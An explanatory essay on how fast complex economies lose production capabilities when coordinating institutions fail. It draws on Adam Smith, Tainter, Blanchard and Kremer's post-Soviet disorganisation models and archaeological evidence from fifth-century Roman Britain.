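# How Fast Complex Economies Lose Capabilities When Coordinating Institutions Fail

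## What it means for an economy to lose a capability

An economy has a capability when people in it can make a given good, or provide a given service, at the usual quality and on the usual scale. Most modern capabilities rely on specialised production, in which people make one thing for a market and depend on others for the rest. Specialised production in turn depends on coordinating institutions that let strangers produce for one another, such as states, currencies, courts, payment systems and planning agencies. When those institutions fail, much specialised production fails too, as happened in the western provinces of the Roman Empire in the fifth century and in the successor states of the Soviet Union in the 1990s. Some of the lost production came back within years, but some took far longer, and in Britain even the potter's wheel disappeared after Roman rule ended.

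How fast an economy loses a capability matters to anyone who has to hold stocks, train successors or decide what to rescue first. Historians, archaeologists, economists and researchers who study forgetting in firms have each worked on part of the problem, but they often mean different things by "loss".

### Specialisation and the size of the market

The standard explanation of why people specialise comes from Adam Smith's *Of The Division of Labor* (1776), which uses the example of a pin factory. Ten men shared about eighteen operations (drawing the wire, cutting it, pointing it, fitting the head) and made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. An untrained man working alone could not have made twenty. Smith attributed the gain to practice, time saved by not switching tasks, and machines. The mix of causes matters if the factory closes, because the men keep their skill for a while but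 immediately lose the arrangement that multiplied their output.

The number of customers limits how far workers can specialise. In a later chapter, *The Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Smith gave the example of a nailer in the remote Highlands of Scotland. Working three hundred days a year at a thousand nails a day, he would make 300,000 nails but could not sell even one thousand there. Keeping him busy would require customers from more than three hundred such districts. So the Highlands had no nailers, the country smith did every kind of ironwork, and each farmer was also butcher, baker and brewer.

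Smith's explanation of growth also applies to decline. A nailer who loses most of his customers has to take up other ironwork, and Smith's figures suggest how much this reduces his output. Boys who had only ever made nails could make more than 2,300 a day. Smiths who made nails alongside other work seldom made more than 800 to 1,000, and a common smith new to the job made two or three hundred bad ones. A shrinking market therefore reduces skill as well as sales, though more slowly. This can happen without anyone forgetting what they know, because the next apprentice never gets the practice.

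Smith's example of a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat shows how far the dependence extends. He traced the coat back through the weaver, the spinner, the dyer and the wool-comber to the shepherd, and then traced the shepherd's shears to a miner, a charcoal-burner, a brick-maker, a millwright and a smith, among others. The dyer's materials came by sea, which added sailors, sail-makers and rope-makers. Few of these people ever met, yet trouble among the charcoal-burners could stop the work of a weaver several trades away, even one with a sound loom and twenty years' experience.

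### What coordinating institutions do

Every link in that chain puts somebody at risk, since one side usually delivers before the other pays. Lamberg, Nykänen and Taskinen base their account of collapse on this risk in *Economic Degrowth and the Collapse of Institutional Order*. Predictable rules and a third party to enforce agreements make it easier to find and monitor partners, so people make more deals and more complicated ones. Lamberg and colleagues expect trade to become smaller and more local where clans or guilds have to enforce agreements.

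With money, a producer does not have to find a customer who makes what he needs. An editor's note in Econlib's text of Smith describes nailers who worked without much money. A dealer supplied their iron and gave them credit for bread and cheese, and they settled the debt in nails. They could still produce, but they probably could not have changed buyers easily.

The number of customers a workshop can reach depends on safe routes. Smith estimated that six or eight men with a ship could move as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty wagons and four hundred horses. He counted the risk of the voyage as part of the price of transport, so pirates or a war at sea would raise that price, as a worse ship would.

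Standards let people buy goods they cannot inspect. The law provided for stampmasters to check cloth in Scotland's linen districts, because false lengths and badly sorted yarn had lowered the price of all Scottish linen, including honestly made cloth, at home and abroad.

Somebody also has to match suppliers with buyers. Merchants do most of this in a market economy, but states do it too. Under the early Roman emperors, about 200,000 heads of family in Rome received free wheat. According to Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), this required a special fleet, wharves on the Tiber and at Ostia, and numerous shipowners and bakers. Soviet planners tried to match suppliers with buyers across a whole economy. Economists have modelled part of the fall in output after central planning ended as a failure of bargaining between firms and their suppliers.

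### Three losses with three dates

"Losing" a capability can mean any of three things, and they run at very different speeds.

- **Output loss:** production falls or stops while the people and equipment still exist.
- **Restart loss:** nobody can resume production without rebuilding equipment, suppliers or teams.
- **Know-how loss:** no living practitioner can do the work, so people must reinvent it or learn it from elsewhere.

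Output can fall very quickly. Tainter quotes Stanley Casson, who saw Istanbul in 1918 after the Turkish government had ceased to function. Abandoned trams littered the roads, the electricity was intermittent, the water was unsafe and much of the police force had turned to extortion. Casson attributed this to about three weeks of neglect by the civil authorities. This is one man's account, published almost twenty years later, but nothing in it suggests that people in Istanbul had lost the skills to run these services.

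An invented glassworks shows how the dates can differ. Six people blow laboratory flasks at a furnace that must stay hot, because its brick lining cracks if it cools. On 1 January the country's payment system fails. The owner can no longer buy soda ash or collect money from customers, but the yard holds ten weeks' supply. That stock acts as a buffer, so the output loss doesn't come until the middle of March, when the workers stop making flasks.

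The owner then burns the remaining fuel to keep the idle furnace warm, hoping for a delivery of soda. If soda had arrived on 31 May, the glassblowers would have been back at work within days. On 1 June the fuel runs out and the furnace lining cracks. The only brickworks that made such linings has already closed, so the lining cannot be replaced and the restart loss occurs in June.

The six glassblowers find work on farms. Two of them could still teach the trade, but neither has a pupil because there is nothing to practise on. The last of them dies thirty-four years later, so the economy loses the know-how a generation after it stopped making flasks.

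A planner would need a different measure to delay each date. Twice as much soda would have delayed the March date to late May without changing the final date. A pallet of spare lining bricks would have delayed the June date. One apprentice with a small furnace might have kept the skill alive for another lifetime. The losses could also have come in a different order. If an epidemic had killed all six glassblowers in January, the know-how would have been lost before the soda ran out. Someone who counted only flasks would have noticed only the March loss.

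### Why a manual is not enough

If the glassblowers had written everything down, it would have helped less than one might expect, because know-how (often called "tacit knowledge" in the literature) is practical skill that people and teams hold, and much of it is never recorded. Smith described how to make a nail in a couple of sentences: one person blows the bellows, tends the fire "as there is occasion", heats the iron, forges every part of the nail and changes tools for the head. A common smith could read that and still make only two or three hundred bad nails a day. The phrase "as there is occasion" doesn't explain how to judge when the fire needs tending, which a smith learns through practice.

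The other difficulty is that a manual covers one workshop but not its suppliers. In Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958), a pencil describes its origins and insists that no single person knows how to make it, including the president of the pencil company and the miner who digs graphite in Ceylon. The eraser alone needs pumice from Italy and a cadmium pigment. Someone with perfect instructions from the pencil factory would still need a supplier who can make that pigment.

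Read was writing a parable, and some of Smith's evidence on nails was secondhand, so neither shows how much of a skill survives in writing. But both give a reason not to count a complete archive as a preserved capability.

### Two theories of collapse

Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means roughly how many distinct parts and specialised roles a society has, and how much organisation it needs to hold them together. A hunter-gatherer society has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. "Established" means that the level has lasted, or been building, for more than one or two generations. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and Tainter classes slower losses as weakness or decline. He treats collapse as basically political, but its usual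 aftermath is economic. Trade shrinks, crafts lose their specialists, and people fall back on techniques that a locality can maintain alone. Simplification is a lasting change of this kind, with fewer specialised trades and exchange over shorter distances.

His explanation is diminishing returns. Societies solve problems by adding complexity (another office, another garrison, another canal), and each addition takes labour and energy to maintain. They try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later ones take more resources and deliver less. As complexity grows, total benefits rise, level off, peak and then fall. Past the peak, people eventually get only the benefits they once had at a much lower level of complexity, while using far more labour and energy to sustain them. A province in that position gains by breaking away. Meanwhile, the centre has used up its reserves on maintenance,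 so a bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have absorbed can cause it to collapse.

Rome is Tainter's main example. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and could stop taxing themselves. The policy of expansion ended under Augustus, which cut off most of these windfalls, but the state still had to pay the army. In AD 64 Nero began adding base metal to the silver coinage, and later emperors continued the practice. This history fits Tainter's theory well, but he concedes that no ancient society that collapsed left the records needed for a quantitative test.

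Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, tested the logic in a simulation instead. Their society has 400 members, all labourers at the start, and its output is

E = R(N_L + N_C^φ)

where R is the yield of the resource in that period, N_L the number of labourers without a manager, N_C the number with one, and φ a bonus for coordination, set at 1.05 in their example. In a good period (R = 1), a hundred coordinated labourers produce about 126 units instead of 100. Whenever output per head falls below what the society needs, it promotes one labourer to administrator, and administrators produce nothing. Early promotions bring many labourers under management, and output rises. Later ones find few left to coordinate, output drops, and the shortage triggers another promotion, until everyone is an administrator and nobody produces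 anything.

The argument is coherent, but in the basic model administrators can never go back to work. That rule probably contributes a lot to the result, since the society survived longer when the researchers allowed occasional random moves between the two roles. The simulation also runs in abstract steps that can't be converted into years.

Lamberg and colleagues argue that a long economic downturn reduces the state income that pays for courts, soldiers and officials, so enforcement weakens, first where it was already thin. People then reconsider whom to rely on. In their reading of the Roman West, landlords, local strongmen and newly arrived military groups offered protection and settled disputes, while large estates and monasteries became self-sufficient enough to do without imperial order. With many small authorities in place of one, long-distance deals became riskier and the market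 shrank. As in Smith's example of the Highlands, a smaller market supports less specialization.

The authors call this a thought experiment and use Rome to illustrate it, so it does not test the theory. But if economic decline helps bring institutions down, some production had already disappeared before the date historians give for the state's failure, and measuring from that date will make the losses look faster than they were.

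The two theories offer limited guidance on speed. Tainter includes "few decades" in his definition of collapse, so cases that meet the definition cannot show that collapses are quick. The build-up can be very slow. In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Tainter (2006) allows that the results of a society's problem-solving may take decades or centuries to emerge. Other writers see slow or interrupted declines in the same famous cases. *Introducing Collapse* treats the end of the Classic Maya as two centuries of change, and *How Civilizations Fall* describes Roman power declining in steps, with each crisis followed by temporary stability at a simpler level. Lamberg and colleagues give no figure in years, but they expect slow erosion followed by changes of allegiance that can come surprisingly quickly.

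*Collapse. Institutional Decline and Breakdown, Its Endogeneity and Its Asymmetry Vis-á-Vis Emergence* argues that formal hierarchies such as armies and state agencies can fall apart fast, while informal institutions, the habits of cooperation learned over a long time, tend to persist on "borrowed time" and may then give way suddenly. If that is right, a trade that relies on custom and acquaintance should outlast one that needs a working ministry, though it may fail with less warning.

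All of these claims are about whole societies, but a society loses different capabilities at different times. Istanbul's trams stopped within weeks, while the invented glassworks kept its skill for thirty-four years after making its last flask. Someone responsible for a water supply or a stock of medicines has to ask more specifically which capability is lost, in which sense, and by when.

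## Why output falls when coordination fails: the former Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its fifteen successor states kept most of the factories and the people who worked in them, yet output collapsed. Economists had some reason to expect a rise, because Soviet prices had steered labour and materials into poor uses and the new governments were getting rid of those prices. Blanchard and Kremer's *Disorganization* (1997) puts official GDP in 1996 at less than half its 1989 level in ten of the fifteen countries. Much business had gone unreported, but the paper also cites an estimate by Kaufmann and Kaliberda that allows for this and still finds a fall of 35% between 1989 and 1994.

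The size of the fall is disputed. Aslund (2001) argued that communist and post-communist statistics were both deeply flawed, that output everywhere fell much less than people believed, and that a few countries grew from the start. The registered falls he criticised ranged from 13% in the Czech Republic to 77% in Georgia. Some of the lost output also had little value. The Moscow Times' *Output Half of 1991* reported that Russian industrial output had dropped 16% in 1993 and 21% in 1994, and that, according to economists, much of the decline was in goods nobody needed. The 35% estimate is probably a better guide to the damage than the official halving, but it is still an enormous fall for countries that had mostly kept their workers and machines.

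### A chain of firms that cannot contract ahead

Blanchard and Kremer trace the fall in output to how planners had arranged supply. Many Soviet firms had, or knew of, only one supplier for an important input and only one buyer for what they made. This did little harm while a planner could order the supplier to deliver. Once firms had to bargain for themselves, production could stop wherever a supplier and buyer failed to agree.

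In their simplest model, a good passes through a chain of firms. The finished good is worth 1, and a half-finished one is worth nothing outside the chain. Nobody can sign an enforceable contract in advance, so each firm has to buy its input and do its work before it negotiates with the next firm. By then it has spent its money and has only one customer, who can use this to demand a lower price. Economists call this problem "hold-up".

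Suppose each pair of firms splits the gain equally. The last firm can sell the finished good for 1, so it pays the firm before it 1/2. That firm knows it will receive 1/2, so it pays 1/4 to the firm before it, and so on back up the chain. After n such bargains, the first processor expects to receive (1/2)^n, which is the most it can offer for the raw material. The supplier of the raw material could instead earn c elsewhere, such as from a private sale or a simpler product. If c is greater than (1/2)^n, the supplier does that and the whole chain stops.

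| Bargains in the chain (n) | What the first processor expects | Largest possible fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 94% |
| 10 | about 0.001 | 99.9% |

With ten bargains between raw cotton and a finished shirt, an outside offer of 0.1 per cent of the shirt's value is enough to divert the cotton. Everyone in the chain could be better off if the shirt were made, but no one can promise the cotton supplier a large enough share of its value.

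The 99.9% figure depends on half-finished goods being worth less outside the chain than the raw material, so it should not be treated as a forecast. If every firm had an alternative at least as good as the supplier's, and the alternatives improved with each stage of processing, the chain would run whenever it was worth running. The model still explains why a mediocre alternative can reduce output so much. It also explains why the loss of the planner mattered, since a planner who could still compel delivery would have kept the chain running for any c below 1.

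Contracts alone would not have solved everything. In a second model, a firm needs n inputs from n separate suppliers and produces nothing if one is missing. Each supplier has an outside offer somewhere between zero and a maximum, c̄, and only the supplier knows how good it is. The firm doesn't know who is bluffing, so it names one price for all of them. A higher price makes it likelier that everyone will deliver but leaves less profit, and the best compromise is

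p = min(c̄, n/(n + 1)).

With four suppliers, the firm never pays any of them more than 0.8. When outside offers range up to 1, each supplier accepts with probability 0.8, so all four accept only 41% of the time. Even counting what the suppliers earn elsewhere, total output falls to about three-quarters of its old level. It recovers fully only when outside offers range up to about 2. Output can therefore fall when private business first becomes possible and stay below its old level until private business pays well.

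### Workers who leave because others may leave

The third model is about key workers, but it applies equally to suppliers who are paid only if the firm succeeds. A firm has n workers who are hard to replace. If all of them stay, each produces and earns 1. If any of them leaves, the firm has to hire a less able replacement, and output per worker falls to γ, which is less than 1. Each worker privately learns of an outside offer and has to decide whether to take it before knowing what the others will do.

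A worker stays if the outside offer is below some threshold c\*, which equals the wage the worker can expect from staying:

c\* = γ + (1 − γ)(c\*/c̄)^(n−1)

The last term contains the probability that all the others stay. Suppose γ is 0.2 and outside offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.01. Hardly anyone has an offer better than 1, and the average offer is about half what the workers earn together. Expected output per worker is 0.92 with two workers but 0.21 with three.

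Output drops suddenly because each worker's doubts add to everyone else's. At first, each of the three workers has about a 1% chance of getting an offer above 1. The small risk that a colleague will leave cuts the wage a worker can expect from staying to about 0.98, so anyone with an offer above 0.98 should go. Knowing this, the others lower their own thresholds to 0.96, then 0.92, and so on until the threshold settles near 0.25. With two workers, the threshold stops at 0.96. If workers could see their colleagues' decisions before making their own, expected output would be 0.97 even with three workers.

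This is the original firm's loss of output, and it excludes what the leavers earn elsewhere. But it suggests that a team can break up even if nobody becomes incompetent and most members have nowhere better to go. When outside offers range up to some intermediate level, such as 0.7, the model has two stable outcomes. Either everyone stays or most people leave, depending on what they expect the others to do. Some firms may therefore fail just because their workers or suppliers expect them to.

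### What normally prevents hold-up

Western economies also have long supply chains. Blanchard and Kremer argue that they don't collapse in the same way partly because firms there can usually find another supplier, even if switching is awkward. Russia could not create these alternatives right away, although retail trade, where new firms can open quickly, did not collapse. Foreign trade can also help. One argument for opening Poland's economy in 1990 was that imports would weaken domestic monopolies.

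Enforceable contracts would remove the problem in the chain model, because each firm could settle its price before spending any money. But Russian courts enforced contracts poorly in the 1990s, and they could take little from a firm that was close to bankruptcy.

Long relationships discourage people from exploiting a partner, since a supplier who expects to sell to the same factory for twenty years will pass up a good offer from another buyer this month. This only works if the factory is likely to survive. If everyone knows when it will close, the supplier has no reason to cooperate in the last month, so it has little reason to cooperate in the month before, and so on back to the present. Blanchard and Kremer think this is one reason the Soviet economy was already deteriorating before reform officially began. There is some evidence that firms took the plan less seriously in the mid-1980s,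 as reform became more likely.

If outside offers are all below 1, a firm with cash reserves can keep its key workers by promising each of them a wage of 1 whatever the others do. Output is then high, and the promise costs the firm nothing extra. Firms in the former Soviet Union seldom had enough money to make such a promise believable, but foreign investors often did.

Firms can also make an input themselves or buy the supplier. Soviet factories had done a lot of this, but to protect against different risks from the ones they faced in the 1990s. One industrial firm kept pigs to feed its workers during food shortages. By the 1990s pork was easy to buy, and a factory was more likely to need a particular engine part that its contacts in the ministry could no longer get. Buying up a whole supply chain also creates a hold-up problem, since the last owner to sell can demand a very high price.

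The models also provide a limited argument for temporarily subsidising old firms. A credible promise to keep a firm running can stop suppliers from leaving too early, provided private alternatives are good enough to attract them but still less productive than the old firm. Blanchard and Kremer still opposed these subsidies in practice, because they expected subsidised firms to delay change and the taxes funding the subsidies to slow the growth of new firms.

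Firms found some ways to coordinate without the state. Recanatini and Ryterman (2001), in *Disorganization or self-organization*, documented business associations that formed early in the transition and coordinated production and trade among their members. They found that the associations reduced the initial fall in output.

### Did complex goods fall furthest?

If broken supply chains caused the fall, goods that need many different inputs should have suffered most. Blanchard and Kremer tested this with figures for 159 goods in nine countries (Russia, six other former Soviet republics, Albania and Macedonia), mostly for 1992 to 1994. They measured the complexity of each sector as

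complexity = 1 − Σφ²,

where φ is the share of each input in the sector's production. A sector with a single input scores 0, and one with ten equal inputs scores 0.9. Bread scored 0.34 and pharmaceuticals 0.92.

Output fell by 46.2% on average. It fell by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points more for a good one standard deviation (0.16 on the index) more complex than another. The difference shrank to about 3 points after controlling for durable goods, which people buy less of in any recession. The relationship remained statistically significant under every combination of controls tested.

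The effect of complexity is still small compared with the collapse. On the simplest estimate, going from bread to pharmaceuticals, which covers most of the index's range, adds about 22 points to the expected fall. The same estimate implies that a good as simple as cotton products, which had the lowest score (0.19), would still have lost about a quarter of its output. The regression has an adjusted R² of 0.72, but it includes a separate term for each country, so that fit can't be attributed to complexity alone.

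A better index might show a larger effect. This one rates logging as more complex than railway equipment, and it counts inputs without distinguishing those with a single possible supplier from those anyone can buy. Random errors of this kind usually make an estimate too small. But the study classified goods only as durable or not, so the complexity figure may include some of the effect of durability. The index helps somewhat in guessing which industries will fall further than others, but most of the fall hit simple and complex goods alike.

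Other researchers have found similar patterns in firms. Marin and Schnitzer (2000), in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, used the same index with a survey of 165 barter deals in Ukraine and again found that firms in more complex sectors grew less. Konings and Walsh (1999), in *Disorganization in the process of transition*, studied 300 Ukrainian firms. Disorganisation held back employment and productivity growth in firms that had existed under planning, especially those with outdated equipment, but it made no difference to new private firms. That fits the theory, since the new firms had chosen their own suppliers. In a companion study, however, Konings and Walsh (1999) compared Ukrainian firms with 150 Russian ones and found that disorganisation constrained employment only in Ukraine.

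### Shortages of materials, then of money

Surveys that asked managers what was limiting production give a more direct view, and they also show how quickly the problem changed. Blanchard and Kremer report these answers from Russian industrial firms, which could name more than one limit:

| Year | Shortage of materials | Insufficient demand | Shortage of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 82% | 4% | 18% |
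| 1992 | 46% | 51% | 45% |
| 1993 | 23% | 41% | 62% |
| 1994 | 19% | 48% | 64% |
| 1995 | 22% | 47% | 64% |

Shortages eased much faster in Poland. The share of firms citing supply and employment shortages fell from 62% in October 1989 to 37% in January 1990, when the government freed prices, and to 10% by April. In early 1996 only 5% of Czech, Hungarian and Polish firms reported shortages of materials, compared with 17% in Lithuania and 25% in Bulgaria. The problem was far worse in Kyrgyzstan in 1993, when shortages of materials were the main business problem for 57% of food processors and 63% of wood and paper firms. Firms in industries that relied on foreign materials reported shortages no more often than others, which suggests that supply problems arose inside the country as well as at its new borders.

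In Russia, though, most of the improvement in supplies had come by 1993, while GDP kept falling in most years until 1998. Shortages of materials therefore explain the early part of the fall better than the later part. By 1993 firms were much more likely to say they had run out of money.

The two problems are hard to separate, since a supplier who doesn't expect to be paid won't deliver. Marin and Schnitzer argue that a moderate shortage of cash can reduce hold-up. When collecting a debt is expensive, a buyer who can't pay up front has some bargaining power against a supplier who would otherwise take too much. But if debts become too hard to collect, the supplier refuses to deal. Barter can then keep some production going, because a claim on a particular load of coke is easier to enforce than one on money. Barter grew from about 5% of Russian firms' sales in 1993 to around 60% in 1998.

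The Ukrainian survey partly fits this account. Firms whose total arrears exceeded a quarter of their output grew faster than those with smaller arrears, while firms that bartered more than 70% of their output did worse than the economy as a whole. However, growing firms may have found it easier to get credit, and the survey covered only firms involved in barter. Among firms that bartered little, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant once Marin and Schnitzer added arrears to the analysis. Payment problems may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of complex supply chains.

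### Rival explanations

Efficient reorganisation explains at most part of the fall in output. Some economists argued that output fell because workers were looking for better jobs and firms were trying new methods. Earle did find that labour and capital in Russia and Ukraine moved from less productive firms to more productive ones after reform, and that this contributed substantially to productivity growth. But a search for better jobs doesn't explain why factories with customers had to stop for lack of materials, or why output in China rose during its transition.

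Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny blamed partial price reform. If the state fixes some prices and frees others, suppliers divert materials from state factories to private buyers who can pay more. This probably accounts for much of the 82% figure in Russia in 1991, the last year before the government freed most prices. It is a less convincing explanation of why a fifth of firms still reported shortages in 1994 and 1995.

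Corruption is harder to tell apart from disorganisation, because the mathematics is nearly the same. In Blanchard and Kremer's example, n suppliers each name a price without coordinating, and only the firm knows what its product will be worth. The firm operates with probability 1/(n + 1), which is a half with one supplier and a fifth with four. The probability is the same if the suppliers are replaced by n officials selling permits. Neither the complexity index nor the shortage surveys can show how much of the fall in output was due to bribes.

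War made the fall in output worse. Dabrowski (2022), in *Thirty years of economic transition in the former Soviet Union*, gives each country's total fall in GDP and lists armed conflicts in Tajikistan, Moldova and the three South Caucasus countries. These five lost 63% of their GDP on average. The other ten lost 42% on average, so most of the collapse would have happened without the fighting. Ukraine, which had no war in the 1990s, lost 59%.

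The republics were also losing their common currency. After independence, their central banks kept issuing credit in roubles, and each could pass part of the resulting inflation on to its neighbours. Most republics had left the rouble by the end of 1993, but by then prices in Ukraine were rising by about 10,000% a year. Economists can't easily separate the effects of this monetary breakdown from those of losing the planners, because both disrupted the same firms at nearly the same time.

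The differences between regions fit Blanchard and Kremer's account but don't prove it. Output fell 50.5% over an average of 6.5 years in the former Soviet Union, excluding the Baltic states, compared with 22.6% over 3.8 years in Central Europe and the Baltics. Soviet planners had made many of the republics more specialised than Poland or the Czech Republic, and the republics were further from Western suppliers. Dabrowski gives more weight to slower reform and worse initial imbalances.

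China began with many small factories and simpler supply chains, partly because Mao had spread industry around the country. Its government also retained political control, kept setting delivery quotas for state factories and supported failing ones, so suppliers had less reason or opportunity to abandon their customers. Uzbekistan, where reform was slow, had the smallest fall in output in the former Soviet Union, at 18%. This would also fit the explanation, but Dabrowski warns that the statistics are least reliable in the countries that reformed late.

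### What came back, and when

Dabrowski's annual growth rates make it possible to estimate when each economy got back to where it had been before the fall:

| Country | Total fall in GDP | Return to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 35% | about 2003 |
| Kazakhstan | 41% | about 2005 |
| Russia | 40% | about 2006 |
| Armenia | 63% | about 2006 |
| Georgia | 78% | not by 2019 (about 83% of it) |
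| Ukraine | 59% | not by 2019 (about two-thirds of it) |

If Aslund is right that the official figures overstate the falls in output, countries recovered earlier than those figures show. Either way, the depth of the fall was a poor guide to how long recovery would take. Armenia lost much more output than Russia but recovered at about the same time. Ukraine got back to about three-quarters of its earlier output in 2008, but its output fell in the global financial crisis and again in 2014 and 2015.

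Russia began growing again in 1999, after the rouble had lost three-quarters of its value against the dollar in a year, making imports expensive. According to Dabrowski, the long slump had left workers, machinery and buildings idle across the region, and firms could put some of them back to work quite easily and cheaply. So even after most of a decade, a good deal of the fall was output loss in the strict sense. Rising oil and metal prices also helped, and he thinks the easy gains had run out before the 2008 crisis. Baranov and Bessonov (2018), in *Взгляд на российскую экономическую трансформацию* ("A View of Russia's Economic Transformation"), also concluded that Russia's recovery phase was over.

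But GDP can recover without the old production restarting. Firms often adapted idle equipment and retrained workers for new purposes, while others had stripped machines for parts. In 1997, Blanchard and Kremer already thought that restoring the old supply networks would probably be impossible in most of the region. The region therefore lost the ability to restart production of some goods, a loss that is not visible in the GDP recovery.

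Figures for separate industries reveal more. Illarionov (2013), in *Industrial Catastrophe in Post-Soviet Russia*, published a series by Baranov and Bessonov that compares output in March 2013 with January 1990:

| Branch of Russian industry | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gas | +17.1% |
| Coal | −3.4% |
| Oil extraction | −6.2% |
| Metallurgy | −7.2% |
| Food | −12.4% |
| Machine building | −16.4% |
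| Chemicals | −50.3% |
| Light industry (textiles, clothing and similar goods) | −84.6% |
| All industry | −22.5% |

After twenty-three years, the worst losses were not in the most complex industries. Cotton, wool and silk products score below average on Blanchard and Kremer's complexity index, while most kinds of machinery score well above it. Complexity may affect how far output falls at first, but an industry's recovery seems to depend more on whether buyers still want its products. Russian textile mills had to compete with imports once the economy opened. Illarionov mentions competition from countries such as China but puts most of the blame on arbitrary government policy.

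The 85% fall in light industry is therefore weak evidence that Russians forgot how to make cloth. Mills may have closed because imported shirts were cheaper, even though plenty of people could still run a loom. Conversely, machine building fell by only 16%, but the country could have lost the ability to make some specialised products. Better evidence of lost know-how would be a factory that had orders, money and materials but could not do the work because the people who knew how had gone.

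## Dating the loss of skills in Roman Britain

Russian officials kept counting tonnes of coal and metres of cloth while their economy collapsed, but nobody in fifth-century Britain recorded production or noted when the last wheel potter stopped working. Archaeologists therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable traces of production such as potsherds, slag and metal pollution in mud. Proxies are good evidence that a craft ended but much weaker evidence of when it ended, and any estimate of how quickly skills were lost depends on that date.

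Rome had ruled Britain since AD 43. In 407 a usurper, Constantine III, took troops from Britain to the Continent. A rebellion against Roman authority followed in 409, and historians usually put the end of Roman rule at about 410. Most of the debate about when skills were lost concerns the next forty years.

### The case for a rapid loss

The best-known evidence is the disappearance of the potter's wheel. Ward-Perkins writes in *A Return to Prehistory?* that potters all over Britain stopped using it in the early fifth century, and that nobody reintroduced it for almost 300 years. Building in mortared stone and brick disappeared too, but people might have given that up because they no longer wanted to look Roman. The wheel had no such associations, and a potter with enough customers had good reason to keep it because it was a fast way to make thin-walled pots. Ward-Perkins concludes that there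 were no longer enough customers to support any specialised potter, though he admits that this is "hard to credit".

Some highly skilled work survived, and a ruler could still pay for a goldsmith, but nobody was making good, cheap pots in bulk. In the early seventh century, mourners at Sutton Hoo buried an East Anglian ruler with superb gold and garnet jewellery made in England. The grave also held a wheel-made pottery bottle, almost certainly a prized import, which Ward-Perkins thinks would have been unremarkable in a Roman peasant's house.

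Ward-Perkins also argues that Britain's economy fell well below its pre-Roman level. In the late Iron Age, southern Britain had imported wine and pottery from Gaul, regional pottery industries, silver coins and coastal trading settlements. None of these turns up reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries. They all came back around 700, about three centuries after Roman rule ended, when potters at Ipswich were using the wheel, kings were issuing silver coins, and London and Hamwic (now Southampton) were growing as ports.

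Historian Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300-525 CE* (2021) lists lost skills including iron and copper smelting, plank making, quarrying, commercial butchery, horticulture, tanning, making pottery on a wheel and building in stone. Most of these skills "largely disappeared" in the generations on either side of 400.

Iron is the clearest example. Archaeologists estimate that Roman Britain smelted more than 2,200 tons of new iron a year in the second and third centuries (Fleming, *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome’s Metal Economy*, 2012, cited in *Scavenging Iron from the Ruins of Roman Britain*, 2025). The few fifth- and sixth-century sites with any sign of smelting typically have only a few kilograms of slag. Roman ironworkers differed from later smiths in scale and organization, not in any secret technique. Separate specialists handled each step from burning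 charcoal to finishing the metal, and merchants moved the product between them. At Inchtuthil, a short-lived Roman fort in Scotland, archaeologists found almost a million nails in standard sizes, with harder steel in the long ones.

As new metal ran short, smiths reused old metal. At Southwark and at Ickham in Kent, deposits from the late 300s contain scrap metal, some of it centuries old, and work at both sites had stopped by 420. At Bath, people hacked the lead clamps out of the temple complex before it fell down in about 450. Fleming (2018), in *The ritual recycling of Roman building material*, dates the steep fall in iron smelting to about 400 and finds that most copper-alloy and lead objects of the fifth and early sixth centuries came from recycled Roman metal. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Medieval recycling* (2010), a report of a lecture by Fleming, most villages had lost the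 ability to smelt but still had a smithy.

People in Britain made pots by hand throughout the 600 years that the same report describes as "a-ceramic" (without pottery), and Ipswich had a wheel-made industry within about 300 years. Taken literally, the term is wrong and could lead a planner to mistake the loss of one technique for the loss of the whole craft.

The scrap at Southwark and Ickham also shows that metal supplies were changing before Roman rule ended, so 410 is too late a starting point for timing the loss of smelting.

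### Why coins can make a craft seem to end too early

Archaeologists date most late Roman pottery by the coins they find with it, but a coin gives only the earliest possible date for the layer that seals it. At Pirton in Hertfordshire, an unworn coin of 388–395 lay in a gully beneath a later surface. That surface could have been laid five years after the coin was minted, or fifty.

This was a small problem while new coins kept arriving. A rubbish pit with plenty of coins from the 350s and none from the 370s was probably full by the 370s, because later coins would otherwise have fallen in. After about 402 new coins stopped arriving, so a pit filled in 405 and one filled in 435 can contain exactly the same coins. An archaeologist who dates the pits by their latest coins will date both, and all the pots in them, to around 400.

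Supplies of new bronze, silver and gold coins to Britain failed at slightly different times. Moorhead and Walton's *Coinage at the End of Roman Britain* finds that very few bronze coins arrived after the mints in Gaul stopped striking them in about 395. New silver became rare soon after 402 and new gold soon after 408. Only about nine bronze coins minted after 411 have been found in Britain, whereas excavators at Richborough in Kent found more than 22,000 from the years 388 to 402.

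People kept using the old coins for a while. They clipped silver from the edges, usually leaving the emperor's head intact, which suggests the coins still had to pass as money. Some coins of 407–8 in the hoard from Hoxne in Suffolk had already been clipped, so they had probably circulated for some time before burial. Moorhead and Walton conclude that coin use dwindled in the early fifth century but may have survived in places until about 430. A pot found with coins of 388–402 could therefore easily have been new in the 420s.

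Pottery styles often lasted too long for archaeologists to use them to date the loss of skills precisely, a problem Gerrard calls "smearing" in *The Ruin of Roman Britain*. Gerrard's example is a common red bowl that potters made from about 240 until at least 400, or eight twenty-year generations. With dates this broad, an industry that closed in ten years can look the same as one that took sixty to close.

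Old pots cause the opposite error. A Roman pot in use in 440 is not evidence that anyone was still making such pots, because people may use them long after the skill to make them is lost. One infant's grave at Baldock, a small Roman town in Hertfordshire, contained a dish from about 90–150, a worn beaker probably from the fourth century, and a handmade copy of a fourth-century bowl. The dish may have come from an abandoned cemetery nearby. Esmonde Cleary's review *Robin Fleming* (2022) describes how people usually responded to the shortage at first by looking after the pots they had and scavenging others.

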